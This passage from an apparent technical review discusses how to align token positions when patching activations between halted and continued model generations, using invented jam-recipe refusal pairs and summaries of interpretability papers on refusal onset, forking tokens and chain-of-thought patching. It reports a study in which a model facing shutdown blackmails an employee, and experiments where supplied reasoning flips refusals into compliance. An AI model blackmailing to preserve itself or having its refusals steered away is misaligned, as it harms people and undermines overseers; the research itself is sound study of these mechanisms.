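States on a shared prefix also differ when the models differ. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used this to study how fine-tuning changes a model. Zhou gave a base model and a fine-tuned version of it the same raw prompt and compared their most probable next tokens. As long as these matched, Zhou added the token to the shared text. The first mismatch determined the position to test and the two tokens to compare: $t^+$, the fine-tuned model's most probable token, and $t^-$, the base model's.

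Zhou then split both models at a fixed layer, about 60% of the way up. Write $U_B$ and $U_D$ for the states that enter this layer in the base model and in its fine-tuned descendant, and $L_B$ and $L_D$ for the layers from there to the top. Any set of states can feed either set of upper layers, which gives four combinations. The outcome for each is

$$Y(U,L) = \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^-).$$

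Replacing the base model's upper layers with the descendant's has one effect on base states and another on descendant states:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

The interaction $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$ measures how much the new upper layers depend on the new lower ones. Zhou replaces the states at every position of the shared text rather than at a single position, lets the upper layers recompute their own keys and values, and reads the outcome at the last position. Patching a model's own states back in reproduced its logits exactly.

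Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the upper layers moved the outcome by 0.76 logits on base states and by 2.44 on descendant states, so $C$ was 1.68. In contrast, the upper layers of a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics moved the outcome on maths prompts by 3.43 logits on base states and 3.28 on its own. Measuring only on descendant states would have shown a large effect in both cases and missed the difference.

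When Zhou picked random later disagreements from the same generations, 56% of the interaction remained. The interaction is therefore not unique to the first disagreement, but choosing the first nearly doubles the estimate compared with a typical later one. When Zhou instead scored the two tokens the models would later disagree on at positions before the disagreement, only 3% remained, so comparing those two tokens is not enough to produce the interaction. This second check is easy to adapt to halted and continued runs. In the second jam pair, the experimenter could score the comma against "for" after "is" as well as after "recipe", and a patch at "is" should have little effect on the score there.

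The four-cell design doesn't work for comparing two runs of one model. Both runs have the same upper layers, so $\Delta_B$, $\Delta_D$ and $C$ are all zero. The design would suit a comparison of a model before and after safety training. Only 75 of the 600 prompts in the five-pair experiment were harmful requests, so its averages mostly describe ordinary instruction following.

Zhou also tested how much the first disagreement affects what follows. Scoring fixed eight-token continuations gave an interaction of 2.71 logits, compared with 1.17 at the first token of the same cases. On grade-school maths problems, Zhou forced either the descendant's token or the base model's, then let the descendant finish freely. The descendant's token led to a correct answer in 74.9% of cases and the base model's in 71.7%; for a second descendant, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%. The first differing token influenced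 the result, but the model usually reached the same outcome with either token.

Individual cases can look much more dramatic. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that favours frequent words. It shows three maths problems on which the original and altered runs diverge at a single token. In one, the original run put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of the count, while the altered run wrote "invited" and included the host. The paper calls these examples illustrative and does not claim they isolate the token's causal effect.

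### Where the outcome becomes likely

The first difference in wording and the point at which a halt becomes likely are two separate positions, and finding the second takes resampling. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token a forking token if exchanging it for another probable token leads to a very different outcome. They searched for such tokens in GPT-3.5 in three stages:

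1. Generate one base response and record the most probable alternatives at every position.
2. For each alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, append it to the base text before that position and sample 30 completions.
3. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each completion.

Weighting the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them gives an outcome distribution for every position. For halts, that distribution is a single number. Let $H(p)$ be the share of continuations that halt when the model samples everything after position $p$, and $H(p,w)$ the share that halt when token $w$ comes next. Then

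$$H(p) = \sum_w P(w \mid x_0,\dots,x_p)\, H(p,w).$$

The halt rate before a token is the average of the rates after each possible token, weighted by probability, so a token can raise the rate only if another possible token would have lowered it.

Consider a third invented jam pair with the original short prompt. The halted run now reads "Here is the recipe you asked for. Sorry, but I cannot share it." The continued run is the same as in the first pair, "Here is the recipe for plum jam", and so on. The runs first differ at position 14, where one has "you" and the other "for". Suppose that resampling from successive prefixes of the halted run gives these rates:

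| Halted run up to and including | Position | Halt rate |
|---|---|---|
| recipe | 13 | 30% |
| you | 14 | 32% |
| for | 16 | 35% |
| the full stop | 17 | 85% |

If "you" and "for" were the only possible tokens after "recipe" and were equally likely, the average halt rate of 30% implies a rate of 28% after "for". The halt rates of the two texts therefore differ by only 4 percentage points at position 14, where the texts diverge. With 100 samples per prefix, the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish the two rates.

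The halt rate jumps at the full stop. Suppose the model assigned 40% probability to the full stop and 60% to a colon. For the average halt rate to be 35%, the rate after the colon must be about 2%. The model can still apologize after a full stop, whereas a colon introduces the recipe.

The original pair is therefore a poor choice for patching, since the contrast between "you" and "for" hardly matters. A better pair comes from sampling new continuations after position 16 and keeping one that continues with the colon. The two runs then share every token through position 16 and differ at the token where the outcome changes. Their states at position 16 are identical, so the patch has to go in at position 17 or later, which raises the separate question of whether to patch at sentence ends.

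Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of responses with at least one abrupt change in the outcome distribution ranged from 0% in a simple coin-flip task to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. It was 43% for general-knowledge questions and 7% for short stories. In a question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" rather than "Robin" and a wrong answer became almost certain. In a maths problem, the outcome depended on an opening parenthesis, so a full stop could plausibly decide between a recipe and an apology.

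They also estimated the probability that a response reaches its end without passing a point where a different token would have changed the outcome. The averages per task ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. These figures need some care because the printed formula, 1 minus the product of the risks at each token, would rise as a response gets longer, whereas the paper describes a rate that falls. The usual formula multiplies the terms (1 − risk).

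The full analysis uses about a million tokens per response. For a halt, resampling at a few widely spaced positions and then filling in the interval where the halt rate jumps uses fewer, but it can miss a rise that reverses before the next sampled position. Taking too few samples at each position can make the rate appear to shift where it hasn't. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls a position forking if the outcome shifts there by at least a chosen threshold, and in one analysis it estimates the shift from 20 continuations per position. With halt rates near 30% and a threshold of 20 points, a test with that sample size would flag roughly one in five unchanged positions by chance.

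Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined this kind of resampling with changes to internal states. They computed a steering vector for an answer by averaging Llama-3.2-3B's states over responses that ended in that answer and subtracting the average over the other responses. They added this vector at one token of a reasoning text and at every token generated after it. In their main example, steering towards the correct answer worked fairly often up to token 114, where the word "loss" made a wrong answer likely, and almost never afterwards. Across positions, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the target answer's probability before steering.

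That evidence comes from four reasoning questions and from continuous steering, so it doesn't predict what a single patch would do. But it suggests intervening before the outcome is settled, which in the third jam pair means position 16 or earlier. A donor state from the same position would add nothing new there. In their example, Zur and colleagues used a vector from late in the responses, around token 200, where the final answer had probably already appeared. An experimenter could likewise copy a state from after the full stop into an earlier position, but this might also import a refusal that the donor had already begun.

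Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution from the state at each token. At layer 8, the error was 0.11 for Llama's own states and 0.19 for the states of a different model given the same text. Llama's states may therefore contain information about its own outcome distribution that another model's states lack. On a shared prefix, such a state could encode a 30% chance of halting, but not the result of the next draw.

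### Resampled and handwritten text

Resampling also works with whole sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues used it to see where reasoning models refuse, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used it to measure how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final decision. In their main scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail an employee to prevent it. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each successive sentence. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

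$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the type of final response when the sentence stays, $A'_{S_i}$ is the type after resampling, and $T_i$ is the replacement sentence. The condition keeps only replacements with a different meaning, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from the other.

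After a sentence is removed, the model can bring the same idea back a few sentences later, which makes the removed sentence look unimportant. To account for this, Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly and computed a second score from continuations in which the idea never returned. On that score, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on blackmail (0.001 to 0.003), while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. A refusal can return in the same way. If the experimenter replaces the full stop in the third jam pair with a colon and the model still apologises a sentence later, the model can halt without the full stop.

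Their comparison of edited and resampled text bears directly on forced openings. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or an alternative plan. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. These changed the rate of blackmail very little. The rest were resampled, meaning that the model had produced them at that point in the text. They had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. The gap was smaller in the text just after the insertion. Resampled sentences shifted the immediate plan in 67% of blackmail cases and handwritten ones in 65%, though the model ignored only 11% of the resampled sentences, compared with 25% of the handwritten ones.

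To match the response prefixes, an experimenter could force "Here is the recipe" after both jam prompts. But if the model would seldom open that way after one of them, the experiment may be measuring the model's reaction to unusual text. Sampling many responses to both prompts and keeping those that open with the same words avoids this problem, though an opening with a probability of 10% takes about ten samples per usable run.

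In a related test in the same paper, Macar and colleagues moved text between prompts instead of states. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint raised the rate of a wrong answer, copied the first sentences of a hinted reasoning text into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers from there. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. They compare the procedure to activation patching.

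For halted and continued runs, the same test shows how much of the difference in halt rate a patch could account for. In the second jam pair, the halt rates after "Here is the recipe" are 80 points apart, and the states at "recipe" may account for part of that gap. If the text is extended to "Here is the recipe, but I" and the halt rates are then 97% after one prompt and 95% after the other, the words of the response are enough to produce the halt after either prompt, and a patch at "I" could shift the rate by only about 2 points.

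## Patching at the final token

Every text has exactly one final token, whatever its length, so pairing the final token of one run with the final token of the other seems to solve the alignment problem. But researchers use the phrase for three different positions:

- the last prompt token, after which the model starts its response
- the last token before a decision, whose state predicts the token that settles the outcome
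- the last token of the finished response, usually an end-of-turn token

In the first two jam pairs, they fall here:

| Position | Halted run | Continued run, short prompt | Continued run, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Last token before the responses diverge | 13 | 13 | 19 |
| Last token of the finished response | 21 | 49 | 55 |

When a model answers a question in one word, the last prompt token is also the last token before the decision, so most researchers have no reason to distinguish the two. They are different tokens when the model halts mid-response. In the third jam pair, the halt rate jumps at the full stop, so the last token before the decision is "for" at position 16, seven tokens after the end of the prompt.

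The last tokens of the finished responses are a poor match. Positions 21 and 49 both hold an end-of-turn token, but position 21 follows a refusal and position 49 follows the complete recipe, so copying the state from 21 to 49 can't stop the recipe. The model uses the state at an end-of-turn token to predict what follows the turn, so the patch could only affect a later part of the conversation.

Moving back one token doesn't help much. The model predicts the end of the turn at both full stops, positions 20 and 48, so swapping their states should leave that prediction nearly unchanged. Copying the state at position 20 into the middle of the recipe, at "with" in position 29, might well stop the recipe there. Copying the state at position 48, where the recipe ends, would probably stop it too. If both states work equally well, the patch has transferred a signal that the text is complete, which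 has nothing to do with refusing.

### How the effect changes with depth

A patch after the last layer gives the recipient the donor's next-token prediction, as it does at the last shared token. It therefore always succeeds, whatever text comes before, and gives no information about where the model computed the decision to halt.

Qasim and colleagues found zero divergence at every layer when they replaced every position, so their result does not apply to patching the final token alone. Their donor prompt was a question about the capital of Australia, their recipient prompt was a question about the language spoken in France, and the patched model output "Canberra" whichever layer they replaced. Patching only the final token before the first layer could not have produced this answer, because both prompts end in the same token and the patch would have replaced an embedding with an identical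 one. The two kinds of patch are equivalent only after the last layer.

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured what a final-token patch does at the depths in between. Each of their prompts combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about the city where the story takes place. They copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from one prompt into another and checked which answer came out. In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 32 layers, the result depended on the layer:

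| Layer of the patch | What the patched model answers |
|---|---|
| Before 13 | the recipient's question, about the recipient's story |
| 15–16 | the donor's question, about the recipient's story |
| After 27 | the donor's question, about the donor's story |

Patching in the middle layers transfers the donor prompt's question to the recipient's unrelated story, and later layers then look up the answer there. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. If the donor's question is about the city and the recipient's story is about Bob in Paris, the patched model answers "Paris", which is not the answer to either original prompt. Patching in late layers instead copies the donor's answer.

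The effect was widespread across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, patching at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct one. Patching also worked when the question came before the story in the donor prompt and after it in the recipient. The copied state therefore seems to represent what the question asks, regardless of its position, which is encouraging for patching between texts of different lengths.

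They also compared the patched run of Pythia-2.8b with a run on an ordinary prompt that contained the recipient's story and the donor's question. The attention patterns and direct contributions of the later components differed by less than 12% between the two runs. At that layer, the mixed state behaved much like one the model produces on ordinary text.

A final-token patch detects when information reaches the last position, so the sharp change at layer 15 doesn't mean that the model works out the question there. Variengien and Winsor think that much of this work happens at the question's own tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last position.

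Another advantage of retrieval questions over halts is that the three possible answers are different words, so the next token alone shows whether the patch carried a question or an answer. In the jam pairs, the next token is a comma either way. The experimenter can avoid this problem by forcing the next token to be "for", as described earlier, and can repeat that test at each layer. A patch after the last layer must have exactly zero effect in this test, because it changes only the prediction that the forced token overrides. Patching there is therefore a useful check on the code.

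### Patching a whole chain of thought into one position

An alignment map can pair a single recipient position with each donor position in turn, so the lengths of the two texts don't matter. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) does this with a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

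They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, under two system instructions. One asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the final number alone. They saved the state of every token in the reasoning and copied each one into the last prompt token of the direct-answer run, at the same layer:

$$h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(\text{direct}) \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{i}(\text{reasoning}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

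After each patch, the model generated a response as usual. The patch counted as a success if the final answer was correct.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Questions with at least one successful patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of patches, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
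| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| States of verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| States of numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0% | 23.2% |

In the 99.5% figure, a question counts as a success if any one of roughly 2,700 attempts works. Each question gets that many attempts because the reasoning averages about 170 tokens in LLaMA and the experiment covers every second layer. The success rates per patch are far lower and are a better guide.

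Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single states contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the written reasoning ends in a wrong answer. A simpler explanation that fits much of the data is that the patch may only need to get the model to start writing out the steps. The question remains in the prompt, and both models can usually solve it when they write out the steps.

The strongest evidence for this comes from the last layer, where Qwen had its highest success rate, 35.3%. A patch there directly changes only the next token, so it can't supply a solution for later tokens to use. In those cases, changing the first word was enough, and the model computed the rest from the question. The types of output are also consistent with this. In LLaMA, 62.5% of patches that led to full written reasoning ended in the correct answer, compared with 10.8% of those that led to a bare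 answer. Verbs produced full reasoning more often than any other kind of token, while numbers mostly produced another number.

States from the start of the reasoning, before the model had written most of the calculation, also worked best. With the longest limit on the response, the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter recovered 80% of LLaMA's questions, close to the 84.6% it gets when simply asked to reason.

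On 100 questions, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the patches that had worked in LLaMA and replaced each copied vector with a random one of the same length. Only 20.7% still produced the correct answer, so the content of the vector matters. But a random vector also doesn't lead the model to predict a sensible first word. States from the reasoning for a different question would be a more informative comparison, because they could start the model reasoning without carrying any part of the solution.

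The choice of recipient position also deserves some care. On 64 questions, they tried every position in the direct prompt and chose the last because patches there had the largest effect. Their measure was

$$\text{PE} = \frac{p - \tilde{p}}{\tilde{p}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the model's original answer before the patch and $\tilde{p}$ its probability afterwards. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives 17. This measures how far a patch pushes the model away from its old answer, and a vector that merely disrupts the model can score highly. For halts, the equivalent mistake would be to choose the position where patches most often end the recipe, without checking whether they end it with a refusal.

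#### Results on other tasks

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks, using only late layers. On average, 17% of the copied states led to a correct answer in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen. Some of these successes are probably lucky guesses, since 46% of Qwen's patches succeeded on the six tasks with two possible answers, compared with 22% on the rest.

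For each question, they then averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had failed, and rotated the state at the last prompt token to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, above what either model achieved with full reasoning. The new vector's length mattered little, as accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% when they inserted it at half to four times its normal length.

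These accuracies don't measure what the model could do on a new question. The labels that sort the states into successes and failures come from the correct answers, so the direction for a question contains information about its answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, the benefit disappeared, with accuracy at 46% in LLaMA and 50% in Qwen. An experimenter who averages the states that made one recipe halt and gets a reliable halt on the same recipe would have the same problem, and would need to test the average on other pairs.

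In the same study, rotating the last prompt state once towards the average of the successful states gave 80% accuracy in LLaMA and 82% in Qwen. When the hook also applied the full rotation at every generated token, accuracy fell to 6% in both models, with responses of about 110 tokens.

For halts, the many-to-one design would copy each state from positions 14 to 21 of the halted run into position 19 of the second continued run. Some of these patches would almost certainly cause a halt. The state of "but" predicts "I", and the state of "I" predicts "cannot", so at a late layer either could push the recipe towards an apology by changing a single word. For each donor state, the experimenter should also run the recipient with the donor's next token inserted as plain text, because a patch is only interesting if it causes more halts than inserting that token does.

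### Where models decide to refuse

Most patching work on refusal looks at the end of the prompt, where there are reasons to expect a signal. When *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) removed the template tokens that normally follow the user's request, all the models it tested refused fewer harmful requests. The paper suggests that a model may not form a refusal signal until it reaches those tokens. But removing them also leaves the model with an unfamiliar format, in which it may continue the user's text instead of answering it, and this could also explain the lower refusal rate.

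*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) locates the decision at one template token in each of four models. In OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it is the token just before the header that opens the model's turn. In the short jam prompt, this is position 8, one before the last prompt token. In GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning first, it is the last token of the prompt. Two studies that both patch "the final token" can therefore be patching positions one or more tokens apart.

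States at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models. At ordinary words in the same layers, the figure is above 33 in all three models for which the paper reports it. Reblitz-Richardson describes the token as a bottleneck. Some of the narrowing is expected, though, because every prompt has the same marker at this position, while ordinary words differ. The low dimensionality alone doesn't establish that the decision happens there.

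The patching results differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped states between matched harmful and harmless requests and measured how far the model's state moved along a refusal direction, but did not check whether the model then wrote a refusal. In layer 16 of Llama, adding the harmful content moved the state towards refusal by 0.142 (95% confidence interval 0.086 to 0.212). Removing it there had no clear effect (−0.014, with an interval that included zero), although removing it in lower layers did move the state away from refusal. Llama's refusal is apparently determined before layer 16, so later patches can't undo it. In OLMo, removal still had an effect at the layer where the study measured the decision.

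Another reason to distrust a null result when patching from the continued run into the halted run is that the patch may be applied at the right token but a few layers too late. Trying several layers would reveal this.

#### Refusal onset against the final token

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect earlier in the prompt than at the final token. The study used pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake", and copied states from the harmful request into the harmless one. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching at the harmful word had an effect from the early layers on, as expected, since the state there contains the word. Patching at the next token had almost no effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues call this token position the refusal onset. The effect weakened at later tokens and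 partly recovered at the last one.

Hu and colleagues compared patching at the onset and at the final token directly, using 160 pairs and two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They varied how many adjacent layers (1 or 3) and adjacent tokens (1, 3 or 6) they patched. With one token and three layers, patching at the onset made Llama refuse more than 60% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 30% at the final token. With six tokens, patching at the final position produced slightly more refusals than patching at the onset. They attribute this to overlap, because the prompts are so short that a six-token window at the end reaches back to the onset. Longer prompts would separate the two positions and test that explanation.

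The comparison has been interpreted as evidence that the final token holds only a weakened refusal signal, but the position of the patch could also explain the difference. A patch at the onset changes the information available to every later token from that position, so it can affect the output through many routes. A patch at the final token can act only through the layers above it, where the model can still attend to the unpatched word "cake". An equally strong signal would therefore have less influence at the end of the prompt than in the middle. The result still helps in choosing a position because it shows where a patch is most effective, but it doesn't measure how much refusal information each state contains.

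They scored the heatmaps by how probable the patch made the words "I'm sorry", but some patches scored well because they made the model write "I'm" and then "happy to help". They therefore separately marked the patches that led to a full refusal. A halt that starts with "but" or a comma needs the same precaution.

The onset comparison can't be applied directly to halted and continued runs. In the first jam pair, the prompts are identical, so every prompt state is too. In the second, the forbidden word "jam" is at position 6 in both prompts and follows the same text, so its state is also identical. The next token is a full stop in one prompt and "for" in the other. Patching at that token would mix any difference in refusal with the difference between ending a sentence and continuing it.

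### Halts later in the response

These refusal studies cover requests that the model either refuses outright or answers. In a halted generation, the model begins to comply and then stops. The halt may come from a refusal signal at the prompt's template tokens, which the response tokens keep attending to until it overrides compliance, or from a new signal that the model forms while writing.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence on this. It used a transcoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as more interpretable features, to track seven features linked to refusal in layers 18 to 24 of a Gemma 2 chat model. On one harmful request, the features were almost inactive throughout a harmful continuation. When the experimenters inserted the template tokens that open a new model turn, the features became active on those tokens and the model switched to refusing. The harmful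 request was still in the context, and these tokens seem to have prompted the model to reassess it.

In this example, the ordinary words of the response carried little of the refusal signal that appeared at the template tokens. A patch from the middle of a continuing response could therefore transfer no refusal signal even though the model can still refuse. But the continuation came from a single prompt and did not halt on its own. A natural halt happens without a new header, so refusal must become more likely at some response token, and the features behind this signal may or may not be involved.

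In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens after the prompt can override whatever the last prompt token encodes. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. In the other direction, supplied reasoning turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The samples are small and the openings were forced, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the model switches between refusing and complying by itself.

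The second jam pair allows a direct test of whether the end of the prompt influences a later halt:

1. Process the long prompt, and copy the halted run's state at position 9 into position 15 at a middle layer.
2. Process "Here is the recipe" on top of the patched cache, so that the model recomputes positions 16 to 19.
3. Sample continuations from position 20 and compare the halt rate with that of unpatched runs.

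Step 2 is essential because if the model writes freely from position 16, the patch may make it refuse in its first word. That would only confirm that the end of the prompt affects outright refusals.

The experimenter can then compare this with a patch at "recipe" in position 19. If both patches raise the halt rate, the end of the prompt probably contributes to the state at "recipe". If only the patch at 19 works, the relevant difference may have reached "recipe" from the framing words without passing through the template tokens, or it may have formed in the response. If only the patch at 15 works, later tokens may be attending directly to the template token. Each position needs its own search over layers, because a layer that works at the end of the prompt could be too shallow at a token in the response. When Hu and colleagues aligned 40 prompts on the harmful word, the layers at which patches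 caused refusals became deeper with each token after it.

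## Patching at sentence, step and section boundaries

Two texts of different length can still have parts with the same role. A halted and a continued response both have a first sentence, and two recipes may both have a step about washing the fruit. An alignment map can pair positions by role instead of by index, so that the state at the full stop of one first sentence replaces the state at the full stop of the other.

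The simplest version uses a phrase that occurs in both runs. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solve arithmetic word problems either with written reasoning or directly. Each prompt included a worked example with the phrase "The answer is", which led the model to use the phrase too, however long its reasoning was. They copied the output of one attention head at one reasoning token into the direct-answer run, at the position that follows the phrase. No single head had a meaningful effect, but a selected set of heads together moved the output towards that of the reasoning run. Head outputs from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations didn't reproduce the effect.

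That landmark comes from the experimenters' prompts. A halted and a continued response usually share no such phrase after they diverge, so the experimenter has to use whatever structure the model produces, such as sentences, numbered steps or headings.

### Spans and schemas

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, match positions by role in order to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough for a model to perform a task. Patching every connection separately is slow, so they estimate each effect from a gradient. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

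$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on an altered prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the outcome measure with respect to the input of $v$.

Automatic methods commonly add up such scores over all positions, which can cause two problems. Scores of +5 at one token and −5 at another cancel out, so an important connection looks irrelevant. A connection that scores 1 at each of ten tokens also outranks one that scores 8 at a single token. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, and the bias towards widespread small effects changed 17.5%. Rankings computed the same way on different subsets of the data differed by less than 4%.

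Keeping positions separate is easy when every example has the same number of tokens. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each example into labelled spans of consecutive tokens. The labels follow the same order in every example, and each token belongs to exactly one span. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both form the subject span, although one is longer. The score of a connection between two spans is

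$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level connections in example $x$ that run between those two spans. Suppose the subject has two tokens in one example, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and a single token in another, with a score of 0.6. The sums are 0.4 and 0.6, so the subject's score is their average, 0.5.

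To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues map its spans to the tokens of each example, disable every connection outside the circuit, and check whether the model still predicts the same token. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement with the full model at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position.

Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas. In the task about dates, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. Small circuits built on that schema agreed less well with the full model than those built on the human-designed schema, which split the year into two halves. When the researchers also marked the tokens with the largest gradients, Claude split the year the same way, and the difference largely disappeared. A schema based only on how a text reads can therefore miss a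 division that affects the model's computation.

For halted and continued responses, a schema lets researchers pool results across examples of different length, but it doesn't determine which token of a short span should supply the state for a given token of a long one. That question doesn't arise in two of Haklay and colleagues' three tasks, because each altered prompt has the same structure as its original (for example, with "1701" in place of "1741").

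Summing scores within a span also brings the length problem back on a smaller scale. After the divergence point, the halted jam run has 8 tokens and the continued run has 36. If every token had an effect of 0.01, the sums would be 0.08 and 0.36, a difference due only to length. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, average over the tokens of each role instead. But averaging dilutes a single strong effect more in the longer run. If one token in each run had an effect of 0.2 and the rest had none, the averages would be 0.025 and about 0.006. Reporting the largest single effect next to the sum or the average would reveal either distortion.

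### Landmarks and linear interpolation

To go from matched spans to matched tokens, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses linear interpolation. Its prompts ask Qwen3-4B to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and they differ in length because time spans and amounts take different numbers of tokens. Each prompt follows a template with headings such as SITUATION, TASK and ACTION. The method finds these headings in both prompts, together with the option labels, amounts and times, and treats them as landmarks. A position $p$ between two landmarks goes to

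$$p' = a_{\text{dst}} + \frac{p - a_{\text{src}}}{b_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{src}}}\,(b_{\text{dst}} - a_{\text{dst}}),$$

where $a_{\text{src}}$ and $b_{\text{src}}$ are the landmarks on either side of $p$ in the source text, and $a_{\text{dst}}$ and $b_{\text{dst}}$ are their counterparts in the other text. A token 40% of the way through a section goes 40% of the way through the matching section.

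The first jam pair has two obvious landmarks after the shared prefix, the divergence point and the end-of-turn token. Matching 14 to 14 and 21 to 49 sends donor position 17 to

$$14 + \frac{17 - 14}{21 - 14}\,(49 - 14) = 29.$$

The full map from the halted run to the continued run is:

| Donor position | Token in the halted run | Recipient position | Token in the continued run |
|---|---|---|---|
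| 14 | , | 14 | for |
| 15 | but | 19 | the |
| 16 | I | 24 | the |
| 17 | cannot | 29 | with |
| 18 | share | 34 | . |
| 19 | it | 39 | pour |
| 20 | . | 44 | clean |
| 21 | *end-of-turn token* | 49 | *end-of-turn token* |

Each pair has only the landmark at the end in common. The halted run's full stop supplies the state for "clean", and one of the recipe's full stops receives the state of "share".

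The result also depends heavily on which landmarks the experimenter picks. Matching the refusal's full stop at position 20 with the recipe's last full stop, at 48, maps "cannot" to position 31 instead of 29. Matching it with the recipe's first full stop, at 17, maps "cannot" to 15.5, halfway between "plum" and "jam".

Interpolation works well in a fixed template because the landmarks are close together and the text between them has the same purpose in both prompts. If an amount takes four tokens in one prompt and five in the other, the map is off by at most one token, and the state still lands within the amount. The study also used a model that never writes out its reasoning before answering, since a reasoning block of variable length would have shifted the positions. Free text has few landmarks, and two responses need not develop at a constant rate between them, so a position 30% of the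 way through a refusal isn't comparable to one 30% of the way through a recipe.

Even a template can fail to align positions when one prompt lacks a whole section. In the study's worked example, one prompt has 166 tokens, including a 24-token section with a deadline of 8 months, and the other lacks that section. The model chooses $20,000 in 6 months with the deadline and $500,000 in 10 years without it. The deadline section has no counterpart in the other prompt, so the map pairs it with part of the ACTION section.

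Patching towards the version without a deadline disrupted the choice most at the deadline tokens, while patching in the other direction restored it most at the start of the response. The study concludes that the model stores the deadline in one place and reads it in another. That is plausible, but the position map could produce part of this contrast, because the states of the deadline section have no matching positions in the shorter prompt. Comparing two prompts that both contain the section, with deadlines of 8 months and 20 years, would remove this problem.

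### Whether boundary tokens carry the relevant information

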